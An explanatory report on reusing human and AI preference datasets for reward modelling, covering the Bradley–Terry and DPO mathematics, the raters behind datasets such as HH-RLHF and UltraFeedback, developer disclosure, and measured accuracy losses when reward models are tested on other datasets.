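# Reusing one preference dataset across many deployments, user groups and purposes

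## What is a preference dataset, and what changes when it is reused?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label recording which response a rater preferred. The rater is usually a person but sometimes an AI model. Developers use these datasets to train chat models on tasks where nobody can write a rule for what makes an answer good. The method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), grew out of work in 2017 on agents playing Atari games and became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it works largely because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

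Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. Developers start with a base model, a language model that has only learned to continue text, and train it on example questions and answers. They then use preference data to shape its tone, formatting and other qualities that are hard to specify. In a further stage, they reward the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The order and number of rounds vary between developers.

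Comparisons from human raters are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries over about six weeks, and larger efforts cost millions. Ideally, a developer would collect new comparisons for each application, but *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) points out that many reward models are trained on a handful of public datasets. Reuse here means training a model for one population, language or product (the target) on comparisons from another (the source).

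### From comparisons to a score

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential preference dataset collected at Anthropic. Paid crowdworkers chatted with language models. At each turn they saw two possible replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and treated the rest equally, so each remaining comparison recorded only which reply the worker chose.

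The next step turns these records into a reward model, which gives any response a score. The developer takes a language model and adds a small layer that converts its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number, r(x, y), for prompt x and response y. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, links the scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

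The log-odds that a rater prefers A to B equal A's score minus B's. A gap of zero means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to A, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, because the gaps stay the same. A score of 7 from one reward model is therefore not comparable with a score of 7 from another.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is:

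loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. It shrinks towards zero as the chosen response's score rises above the rejected one's, and grows steadily as it falls below. If a share p of raters chooses A over B, the average loss for a score gap d is −p ln σ(d) − (1 − p) ln σ(−d), which is lowest where σ(d) = p, or d = ln(p / (1 − p)). The ideal score gap therefore depends only on the share of raters who chose A, not on who the raters were or why they chose as they did.

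Giving each answer a single score also rules out some patterns of choice. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes that the Bradley–Terry model cannot properly represent cyclic preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. Pooling groups with different but consistent tastes can produce such a cycle. Suppose a third of people rank the answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A, and the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score.

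### How the score shapes a chat model

In reinforcement learning, the chat model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting point. Training maximises the average score r(x, y) minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution of responses has moved from the original. The developer sets β to control how much movement to allow.

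Best-of-n does not change the chat model. The chat model writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so if response A scores slightly above response B, the user gets A whenever these two are the candidates.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chat model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Its loss has the Bradley–Terry form, with β ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) in place of the score, where π is the probability the model being trained gives a response and π_ref is the probability it gave before this training. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones. The expression that replaces the score is an implicit reward, so a developer who uses DPO on someone else's dataset adopts its raters' judgements, just as a developer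 who downloads a reward model does.

DPO relies on the fact that the best achievable model under the reinforcement learning objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β), up to a constant. It therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by e^(gap/β). With β at 0.5, an 80–20 split among raters in favor of A, which is odds of four to one, multiplies the model's odds of writing A rather than B by 16. A modest majority among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, which is one reason the source of the votes matters.

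Bai and colleagues checked whether the gap between a reward model's scores for two replies matched the rate at which their crowdworkers chose one over the other. The match was very good for a model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, and slightly worse for one that also covered harmlessness. They concluded that the scores could predict what users would prefer, provided those users are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution", a condition that may not hold when the dataset is reused.

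### What reuse can change

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the process behind a preference dataset as a product of three distributions:

Pr(prompt) × Pr(two responses | prompt) × Pr(label | prompt, two responses)

To build a preference dataset, people write prompts, one or more models write candidate answers to each, and a rater picks one. A new deployment can differ from the old one at any of these steps. Its users may ask different things, the model being trained may write different answers, or people may judge the same answers to the same question differently. Only the last change involves a difference in values, so a reward model trained on the old data can fail on new prompts or answers even if the old and new users would agree about every pair of answers.

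This happens because a reward model learns from a limited sample. It picks up whatever patterns predict the labels in that sample, and some of these don't hold for new prompts and answers. For example, Movva and colleagues found that in Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The raters seem to have disliked the mentions because sustainability had nothing to do with their prompts. A reward model that learned to penalize any mention of sustainability would mark down good answers for a user who asks how to cut a household's emissions.

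A change in the answers can do similar damage. In one test item from Bai and colleagues, a user asks how American presidential elections work. One reply admits to not knowing, and the other gives a fluent explanation that contains errors. The reward models strongly favoured the wrong explanation. Bai and colleagues suggest that this explanation lay outside the training data, since people had written it and the training comparisons contained only text from models. The crowdworkers' choices may also have contributed, because they did little fact-checking and often chose replies with dead links. The same researchers found that the reward models were less accurate when both replies in a pair had high scores. A reward model trained on the output of older, weaker chat models has to judge more of these pairs when a developer applies it to a better chat model.

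For this reason, many developers want comparisons between answers from the model in training or its close relatives. Lambert reports research supporting this, but also describes a rival theory that the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses matters more than which models wrote them. The developers of the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their chosen responses from a large Qwen model and their rejected ones from a very small Qwen model. If the rival theory is right, old answers hinder reuse less than the usual advice implies.

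Differences in judgement are hard to isolate. Movva and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of several datasets, had a language model mark which of two responses showed a given trait more, and estimated how the trait affected a response's chance of winning. Flippant jokes helped a response in comparisons from Reddit and from the public voting site Chatbot Arena, but hurt it in comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers. People on Reddit also ask different things and make different jokes, so the reversal could come from the prompts, the responses or the judgements. A clean test would show both groups the same prompts and responses.

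Instructions affect the labels too. For part of their data, Bai and colleagues told workers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful of each pair. The workers chose those replies because they were told to, not because they valued harm. Anyone who reuses these labels without reversing them trains a model to favor harmful replies.

The remedy depends on what has changed. If the prompts or answers have changed, new comparisons labelled by the original raters would fix the problem. If the target users judge answers differently from the original raters, the developer needs labels from those users, because more labels from the original raters would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

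### A worked example

Suppose that, for one prompt, raters in the source group prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A reward model that fits their preferences perfectly scores A higher than B by ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Target users see the same two answers and prefer A only 30% of the time. The reused model still ranks A first, so it mispredicts 70% of their choices. A model trained on the target users' own labels would rank B first and predict 70% of their choices correctly. The transfer gap is the target-trained model's accuracy on the target users' choices minus the source-trained model's, which here is 70% − 30% = 40 percentage points.

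A developer might respond by adding some labels from the target group. If the original labels outnumber the new ones nine to one, the pooled preference for A is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, and the score gap becomes ln 3 = 1.10.

| Labels used for training | Share preferring A | Score of A minus score of B | Accuracy for target users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source only | 80% | 1.39 | 30% |
| Nine source to one target | 75% | 1.10 | 30% |
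| Equal numbers | 55% | 0.20 | 30% |
| Target only | 30% | −0.85 | 70% |

The minority's labels narrow the gap between A and B slightly but don't change their order. B overtakes A only when the target group supplies more than 60% of the labels. A routine test wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model scores 75% on fresh labels from the nine-to-one pool, the best any single ranking can do there. That score is a weighted average of 80% for the majority and 30% for the minority.

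The same arithmetic applies when the dissenting labels are mistakes. Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models of several sizes on them. The models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, while their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. This robustness is useful when the reversed labels are errors, but it also removes a minority's ranking from the model when those labels reflect the minority's settled tastes.

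The scores of real reward models may reveal even less disagreement than the example suggests. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets with several raters per pair, and found real disagreement over which response was better in 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other. Reward models gave these disputed pairs score gaps similar to those of pairs on which raters agreed. One cause is the common practice of replacing the individual labels with the majority's choice. This turns an 80–20 split into 100–0, and for a unanimous pair the loss keeps falling as the score gap widens, without limit. However, training on every rater's label did not solve the problem.

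### The ceiling set by disagreement

No reward model can predict every choice of people who disagree with one another. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) collects figures for how often two human judges agree: 63% for summaries in English, 67% for summaries in Spanish, and 63% and 66% in two studies of dialogue. Guessing would give 50%. Shen and colleagues cite higher figures of 76% for another summarisation dataset and 73% for general instructions. An accuracy of 70% may therefore be close to the best a reward model can achieve.

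The ceiling is higher than the agreement rate, though. Suppose each rater independently picks the majority's favourite with probability q. Two raters agree when both pick the favourite or both pick the other answer, with probability q² + (1 − q)². In the source group of the example, q is 0.8, so two raters agree only 68% of the time, yet a model that always ranks A first matches 80% of their choices. By the same formula, 63% agreement gives a ceiling of about 76%, and 67% agreement gives about 79%. *TripScore* (2025), a study of AI travel planning, made the same kind of calculation for judgements with three possible outcomes and estimated a ceiling of 83.9% from 71.7% agreement between raters.

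These figures assume that every pair is equally contentious. At the other extreme, where raters agree completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, the best possible accuracy is no higher than the agreement rate. With 63% agreement, the best possible accuracy therefore lies between 63% and 76%. Bai and colleagues found weak evidence that models can exceed the lower figure. On about 320 comparisons, which they suspected were unrepresentative, their largest reward model agreed with the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

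Part of the disagreement is also predictable. Zhang and colleagues traced over 75% of the disagreements they studied to factors such as a response's length, its complexity or an ambiguous prompt, and judged that most reflected individual taste rather than carelessness. A reward model that scores a response the same way for every user cannot match everyone's preferences in these cases, but one that takes the user into account could predict some of them correctly.

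Each population also has its own ceiling. In the example, it is 80% for the source group and 70% for the target users, who disagree more among themselves. A reward model that scored 80% on the source and 70% on the target would therefore have lost nothing by being reused. The transfer gap accounts for this because it compares the reward model with a target-trained model, which is subject to the same 70% ceiling.

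## Which datasets are reused, and whose judgements do they contain?

How well a reused preference dataset suits new users depends partly on who made the comparisons in it, and open research often reuses the same few datasets. Shen and colleagues chose four for their study because earlier papers used them often: HH-RLHF (the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons from Anthropic's crowdworkers), UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and votes from Chatbot Arena. Movva and colleagues analysed seven widely used datasets, including three of those four. Older datasets are still used. Two of the six datasets in the experiments in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) were the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF, which was by then four years old.

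The table describes five of the datasets that recur. People labelled four of them, and GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, labelled the other.

| Dataset | Comparisons | Raters | Task | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 | At least 115 paid crowdworkers in the US | Choose the more helpful and honest reply or, in the harmlessness half, the more harmful one | Training Anthropic's research assistant |
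| OpenAssistant | About 18,000 | Volunteers from a project with over 13,500 contributors | Rank replies, most of them by other volunteers | Open research on chat assistants |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | Score four answers on four qualities | Giving open developers feedback data on a large scale |
| PRISM | 27,172 | 1,500 people | Rank answers in conversations about values | Studying how preferences differ between people |
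| Community Alignment | 233,319 | 3,603 paid people in five countries | Choose one of four answers | Training models for people with different preferences |

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) give the figures for HH-RLHF, PRISM and their own dataset, Community Alignment, in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) counted the pairs in OpenAssistant and in the dataset they built in *UltraFeedback*.

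### The human raters

HH-RLHF records the choices of a small group of people in the United States. Anthropic's demographic breakdown covers 115 general workers and lists 28 selected workers separately, so the total may be somewhat higher than 115. Raters made more than a thousand choices each on average, but when Anthropic's researchers first reviewed the work, about 20 people had produced 80% of it. The researchers decided whom to keep by how varied and sophisticated each worker's conversations were, not by which replies the worker chose. Of the 28 selected workers, 68% were white and 71% had a degree. The researchers had also tried workers from other countries. Spot checks suggested that their work was worse, but the researchers did not study the difference systematically.

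Some of the judgement in HH-RLHF is Anthropic's own. Its researchers told the workers that lying isn't helpful. A message to the selected workers also suggested asking the model whether it had a family, and encouraging it to admit to being an AI. The public files don't show which worker made which choice, so a developer worried about the influence of the 20 busiest workers can't remove their labels or give them less weight.

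OpenAssistant drew on far more people. According to *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023), more than 13,500 volunteers wrote prompts, replied as the assistant and ranked one another's replies. In their guidelines, the researchers asked for replies that were polite, helpful, concise, friendly and aware of safety. When volunteers ranked the same replies differently, the researchers merged the rankings into one. Here too, a few very active users did a large share of the work.

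The project's researchers describe the raters as 89.1% male, with a median age of 26. These figures appear to come from a survey that they posted on the project's Discord chat server. Only 270 people, about 2% of the volunteers, answered, and Kilcher and colleagues warn that active members were more likely to respond. The makeup of the other 98% is unknown. The messages are in 35 languages, but English and Spanish dominate, partly because the project began among English-speaking developers and prominent figures in the Spanish-speaking machine-learning community promoted it.

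PRISM and Community Alignment were built to record differences between people, so both link each choice to a rater. Only 1% of PRISM's comparisons are not in English, and the part with a balanced mix of ages, genders and ethnic groups covers 473 people in the US and the UK. Community Alignment has raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English. Zhang and colleagues at Meta hired these raters through a data-labelling platform, trained them, tested their attention, and paid them between $28 and $90 an hour depending on country and education.

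Even Community Alignment is not a representative sample of the five countries it covers. Its balanced subsets contain 2,215 of the 3,603 raters, and the Meta researchers avoid calling these subsets representative because they were not matched to the population on education or region. A developer who trains on the whole dataset is using judgements from a less balanced group than its description might suggest.

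At least ten people judged the same answers to each of the dataset's 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare their judgements directly. In the older HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets, each prompt has a single rater.

### Votes and merged labels

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) uses votes on Reddit comments as preference labels. The voters were reacting to a discussion, and no researcher told them what to reward. Movva and colleagues used two releases of public votes from Chatbot Arena, named 100K and 140K for their approximate size. The age, nationality and background of the Reddit and Arena voters are unknown.

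Votes need more interpretation than a direct choice between two answers. Following the advice of SHP's creators, Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the losing one. They also took no more than 1,000 examples from any one Reddit community, to stop the largest communities from supplying most of the judgements. Two developers can therefore both train on SHP but use judgements from rather different groups of people.

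PKU-SafeRLHF contains human judgements about safety. In the version that Movva and colleagues used, one label combines several attributes of the responses. This suits a standard reward model, which needs a single winner, but a developer with only the combined label cannot tell which attribute decided it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series also uses human annotators, and its third release covers various tasks and languages.

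### When the rater is a language model

Cui and colleagues built UltraFeedback because human feedback was slow and expensive to collect, and existing open datasets were small or narrow. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six existing datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. They then showed GPT-4 all four answers together, and it scored each from 1 to 5 on following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The researchers gave GPT-4 written descriptions of what each score meant and asked it to explain its scores. The pool of 17 included GPT-4, so it sometimes scored its own answers.

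The researchers averaged the four scores to get one reward for each answer. Suppose answer A scores 5 for following instructions, 3 for truthfulness, 3 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while answer B scores 4, 5, 5 and 3. B wins by 4.25 to 4. If helpfulness counted double, A would win by 4.2 to 4. GPT-4's scores are the same in both cases, but the researchers' choice of weights changes which answer is preferred.

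OpenAI trained GPT-4, which produced the scores in UltraFeedback, partly on comparisons from human raters. Those raters' preferences may well influence the scores, so listing the rater as "GPT-4" is accurate but incomplete. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documents of large developers and found no information about who the human raters were. Outsiders also cannot check how much the raters' preferences influence the scores, or in which direction.

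*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, makes the related criticism that AI labelling moves decisions away from the people who contribute data and towards the judging model and whoever writes its prompt. The case for AI labels is that the prompt can at least be published. Anthropic made this argument for its constitution, a list of principles that an AI model applies when it generates training data. It argued that the constitution makes values explicit, whereas human feedback leaves them implicit in thousands of choices.

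Written principles still have authors and sources. The review describes the sources behind Anthropic's original constitution as Western and liberal-democratic, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic has defended that choice by pointing out that people from different legal and cultural backgrounds drafted the declaration and, as Chalkidis records, that all 193 UN member states have ratified it at least in part. Publishing the principles makes this dispute possible, but doesn't settle how a model will apply them when they conflict or leave a question open.

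Later researchers can also lose the distinction between human and AI labels when they reuse a dataset. Le and colleagues studied whether a strong reward model can learn from a weaker one. They trained the weak model on half of each dataset, had it relabel the other half, and trained the strong model on the new labels. They call all the original labels "gold", including GPT-4's labels for UltraFeedback. The term makes sense within their experiment, where it only distinguishes the original labels from the weak model's. But the strong model trained on the relabelled half of UltraFeedback learned from a small model's imitation of GPT-4, without any direct human labels.

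### How judgements pass from one project to another

The simplest way to reuse a preference dataset is to train a reward model directly on someone else's comparisons. Developers also combine datasets. Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, released in 2023, partly on HH-RLHF, SHP, comparisons from OpenAI and votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Chalkidis reports that Meta started with these open datasets while it was still collecting its own, and kept them in the final mixture. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons itself. Shen and colleagues put the number of examples used for the model at 2.9 million, which implies that about half came from elsewhere.

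Anthropic itself reused existing judgements before anyone reused HH-RLHF. Its researchers first trained their reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, then on their crowdworkers' choices. The reward models therefore also reflected the judgements of website users who had never seen a chat assistant.

The datasets in a mixture can disagree, and the largest then has the most influence. Movva and colleagues say mixing is common and warn that it can give a model contradictory signals, because Anthropic's crowdworkers liked replies that deflected unethical requests while Arena voters disliked refusals.

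Some mixtures are themselves available to download. One is the preference data for the 8-billion-parameter model in Tulu 3, a family of open models. It combines answers from the model being trained with answers from other models. When the data is used to train a different model, none of the answers come from the model being trained, so the mixture loses a feature its designers intended.

Ready-made reward models make it even harder to tell whose judgements they contain. Cui and colleagues released one called UltraRM, built on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model. They trained its main version on UltraFeedback, SHP, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. Its single score blends the judgements of GPT-4, Reddit voters, OpenAI's raters and Anthropic's crowdworkers, and users can't separate them. Cui and colleagues compared UltraRM with four other reward models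 that anyone could download in 2023. One came from the OpenAssistant project, but its developers had also trained it on WebGPT, a set of comparisons from OpenAI, so its name doesn't fully indicate whose preferences it learned.

Developers can then use a reward model to make new preference data. For Qwen 2, Alibaba generated several answers to a prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the chat model on that pair with DPO. Alibaba does not describe the people whose rankings it collected. If a developer made pairs this way with a downloaded reward model, the original raters' tastes would decide every comparison in the new dataset, even though it would contain none of their labels.

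A reward model can inherit preferences from the language model it starts from. Shen and colleagues trained some of their reward models from Llama 2's chat version, which Meta had already tuned using part of HH-RLHF. A developer who builds on such a model and collects new labels from local users is still starting with a model shaped partly by the judgements of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Shen and colleagues suggest that the chat model should learn less from further training on HH-RLHF because it has already learned from some of its comparisons.

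### What large developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely trace any of these routes for commercial models. Chalkidis examined the public documents for six model families (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen), asking ten questions about each and grading the answers from 0 to 4. In the survey, last updated in September 2025, Chalkidis found detailed information only for early versions of GPT, Claude and Llama, after which disclosure fell sharply or stopped.

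OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes its raters in detail. The company hired about 40 contractors, of whom 53% lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the US. Three quarters were under 35, and 90% had a university education. OpenAI chose them partly because their rankings agreed with those of its own researchers, and acknowledged that the model reflected the preferences of a specific group, not "human values" in general. Raters chosen for agreeing with the developer will show less disagreement than the public would, however varied their nationalities.

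By 2025 this kind of detail had largely disappeared:

- OpenAI's document for GPT-5 does not explain how the company used human comparisons, or whether it used any.
- Anthropic's document for Claude 4 mentions data-work platforms whose workers select preferred answers, but gives no numbers or demographics.
- Meta's document for Llama 4 refers to a combination of human data from vendors and synthetic data.
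- Alibaba's document for Qwen 3 names helpfulness, engagement and style as aims of preference training, without describing any raters.

Google's documents for Gemini and Gemma never give the size of the preference data or explain how the company chose its raters.

Chalkidis suggests several possible reasons besides commercial secrecy: companies now write more about reasoning and tool use, their methods for collecting feedback may not have changed enough to seem worth reporting, and AI models produce a growing share of the data. Meta wrote that most of Llama 3's training data was "model-generated". Journalists have reported that companies outsource much of the remaining human labelling, mainly to poorer countries, which developers do not acknowledge in their documents. The well-educated American crowdworkers of 2022 may therefore not be representative of the people who label data for current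 commercial models.

The lack of published data also helps to explain why HH-RLHF has been used for so long. Of the six model families, only Claude has a published preference dataset, HH-RLHF. OpenAI released two earlier datasets, on summaries and on long answers to questions, but not the comparisons used to train its GPT chat models. Open developers can use datasets such as SHP and HelpSteer, though Chalkidis notes that it is unclear how closely these resemble what the companies use.

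### Why developers reuse data

Cost is the most obvious reason to reuse preference data. Kilcher and colleagues started OpenAssistant because human feedback was expensive to produce and companies usually kept it private. They also reused some of their own data. Volunteers ranked replies to help control quality and filter spam, and since the researchers were collecting these rankings anyway, they trained reward models on them. The reward models were therefore trained on rankings of replies written by people, but used to score replies from a chat model. Reinforcement learning improved their chat models less consistently than it had improved OpenAI's, and they suspect that this mismatch was partly responsible.

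Reuse may also save less money than the size of the public datasets suggests. Shen and colleagues found that about 10,000 comparisons, or a tenth of a dataset, were often enough to perform well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. In one case, 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. They concluded that relevance to the task can matter more than size. A developer who cannot afford to collect a dataset as large as HH-RLHF might still be able to pay for a smaller one from people whose judgements suit its purpose.

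Speed matters even to companies that can pay to collect their own data. Meta used open datasets for Llama 2, which let it begin training reward models before its own comparisons arrived. AI labels are faster still to collect, and Cui and colleagues expected the quality of these labels to rise as the judging models improved, without recruiting better raters.

Researchers also reuse familiar datasets to make their results comparable. If two teams test different training methods on different data, they can't tell whether the method or the data explains a difference in results. Each study that uses a dataset therefore gives later teams another reason to use it. Shen and colleagues, for example, chose their datasets because others had used them often. These reasons for choosing a dataset don't depend on whether its raters resemble the people who will use the finished model.

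Developers also have little local preference data for many languages. HH-RLHF is entirely in English and PRISM almost entirely so. When Zhang and colleagues at Meta described Community Alignment, they knew of only one other open multilingual dataset of human preferences, OpenAssistant, which is heavily tilted towards English and Spanish. Community Alignment adds French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi, and NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 adds some further coverage. A developer whose users speak other languages must either pay for new comparisons or rely on judgements that other people, or an AI model, made in another language.

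## How much accuracy does a reward model lose on another dataset?

The first large experiment on training with other people's comparisons had encouraging results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained a model first on comparisons from public websites, a stage they called preference model pretraining, and then on a small target dataset. Anthropic later used the same order with its crowdworkers' choices.

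The first stage of training used about 8.3 million comparisons. In 5.8 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers and 1.1 million pairs of Reddit comments, users' votes decided which was better. The other 1.4 million pairs were Wikipedia passages before and after an editor reversed suspected vandalism. The researchers then trained the models on small samples from quite different tasks, such as judging summaries, choosing the most sensible ending to a description and answering ethical questions. With only 500 comparisons from the new task, models with more than about a billion parameters did clearly better if they had gone through the first stage. With 5,000 comparisons, the benefit was smaller.

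All of these models were eventually trained on target data. The results therefore show that judgements from another dataset can give a reward model a head start, but not how it would perform without target data.

In the same experiments, borrowed data worked better when the model learned from it only to recognise answers as good or bad, rather than to judge which of two answers ranked higher. The simpler training gave accuracy about 5 percentage points higher with 500 comparisons from the target dataset, and 2 points higher with 5,000. Askell and colleagues suspected that a model which has learned one detailed ranking must partly unlearn it before it can learn another. To test this, they invented a ranking of 676 letter pairs and pretrained models on versions scrambled to different degrees. The more scrambled the first ranking was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct one.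 Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model with no pretraining.

### The first tests without target data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a reward model on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles without further training. Their 6.7-billion-parameter model agreed with the labellers' choices on news 66.5% of the time, compared with about 70% on Reddit. Two labellers agreed with each other on news 66.9% of the time, so the reward model seemed to have lost very little accuracy.

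On the news summaries, choosing the longer summary matched 62.4% of the labellers' choices. The reward model beat that rule by only 4 points, compared with 13 to 16 points on Reddit. Much of its success on news could have come from scoring longer summaries higher, a tendency the researchers also found in other tests. They had no reward model trained on news comparisons, so it is unknown how much accuracy was lost by moving from Reddit to news. The project's own labellers judged both kinds of summary, so the test changed only the texts.

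Tests across whole datasets were less encouraging. In *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model on each of five datasets, including OpenAssistant and the two halves of HH-RLHF. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model, these reward models averaged 69.3% accuracy on their own datasets. When the researchers averaged the five models' scores for each answer, accuracy fell to 58.2%, even though one of the five had always been trained on the dataset being tested. Part of the loss may be due to differences in scale, since models whose scores varied more had more influence on the average.

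### Six datasets tested on one another

Le and colleagues measured how much accuracy reward models lose when tested on a different dataset. They used three datasets about helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3) and three about harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, which judges answers on several criteria for responsible AI). Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless are the two halves of HH-RLHF. The researchers trained 8-billion-parameter reward models from the Llama and Qwen families on one dataset at a time, then tested them on the other two in the same category without showing them any examples from those datasets. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

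The table shows results for models trained on the datasets' original labels. The gaps are calculated from unrounded accuracies, and a negative gap means the borrowed data gave the better result.

| Training data | Test data | Llama accuracy | Llama trained on the test dataset | Llama gap (points) | Qwen gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 61.0% | 72.6% | 11.7 | 12.9 |
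| HelpSteer3 | UltraFeedback | 73.5% | 77.3% | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Anthropic Helpful | HelpSteer3 | 67.8% | 79.3% | 11.6 | 13.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback | 71.5% | 77.3% | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| UltraFeedback | HelpSteer3 | 71.3% | 79.3% | 8.1 | 9.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 64.7% | 72.6% | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Anthropic Harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 89.3% | −3.4 | −5.2 |
| Anthropic Harmless | RAIL | 90.2% | 91.1% | 0.8 | 4.5 |
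| PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic Harmless | 64.9% | 72.5% | 7.7 | 8.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RAIL | 81.2% | 91.1% | 9.9 | 10.5 |
| RAIL | Anthropic Harmless | 70.2% | 72.5% | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| RAIL | PKU-SafeRLHF | 96.5% | 89.3% | −7.2 | −7.3 |

The average gap is 5.22 points, with 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. A loss of this size matters more than it may seem because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, so its advantage over guessing was slightly less than half that of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful itself.

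The same model scored 79.3% on HelpSteer3 itself, 18 points higher than on Anthropic Helpful. Only part of this gap is due to reuse. Even a model trained on Anthropic Helpful reaches only 72.6% on that dataset, which accounts for almost 7 of the 18 points.

The average gap for harmlessness is low partly because it includes four negative gaps. All four come from tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, where models trained on other datasets beat the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF's own labels. The model trained on RAIL did so with 7,862 training comparisons, against 26,874 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The PKU-SafeRLHF model was evidently far from the best possible. Its training labels may contain more errors than the test labels, or follow rules that are harder to learn. The average gap over the other 20 results is 7.4 points.

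The change in accuracy also depends on the direction of transfer. A reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF lost about 10 points when tested on RAIL, while one trained on RAIL gained about 7 when tested on PKU-SafeRLHF. A developer therefore can't predict the loss from how similar two datasets seem.

Le and colleagues also trained the large models on source labels produced by a small model. With ordinary training, this widened the average gap from 5.22 to 6.37 points, so using the small model's labels reduced accuracy much less than moving to another dataset did.

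### Why the cause is unclear

The datasets differ in too many ways to tell from these results why accuracy falls. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or pieces of words) and its preferred answers 389, compared with 162 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. The answers also come from different models and were labelled under different rules. Anthropic's crowdworkers simply chose between two replies, several annotators graded each HelpSteer3 pair by strength of preference, and GPT-4 scored UltraFeedback's answers on separate qualities. Le and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of these differences.

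Among the helpfulness datasets, the largest losses occur between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful, which have the longest and shortest answers. Models trained on RAIL lost only 2 to 3 points on Anthropic Harmless, which has prompts and answers of similar length, while models trained on the less similar PKU-SafeRLHF lost about 8. However, datasets with similar texts may also have similar labelling rules, so these comparisons don't show that length is responsible.

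A preference for long answers is unlikely to explain the losses on helpfulness. The preferred answer is longer in 56% to 59% of pairs in all three helpfulness datasets, so a model that had learned only to favour length would do about equally well on each. It would do badly on the harmlessness datasets, where the preferred answer is longer in only 34% to 43% of pairs, but the researchers did not train models on one category and test them on the other.

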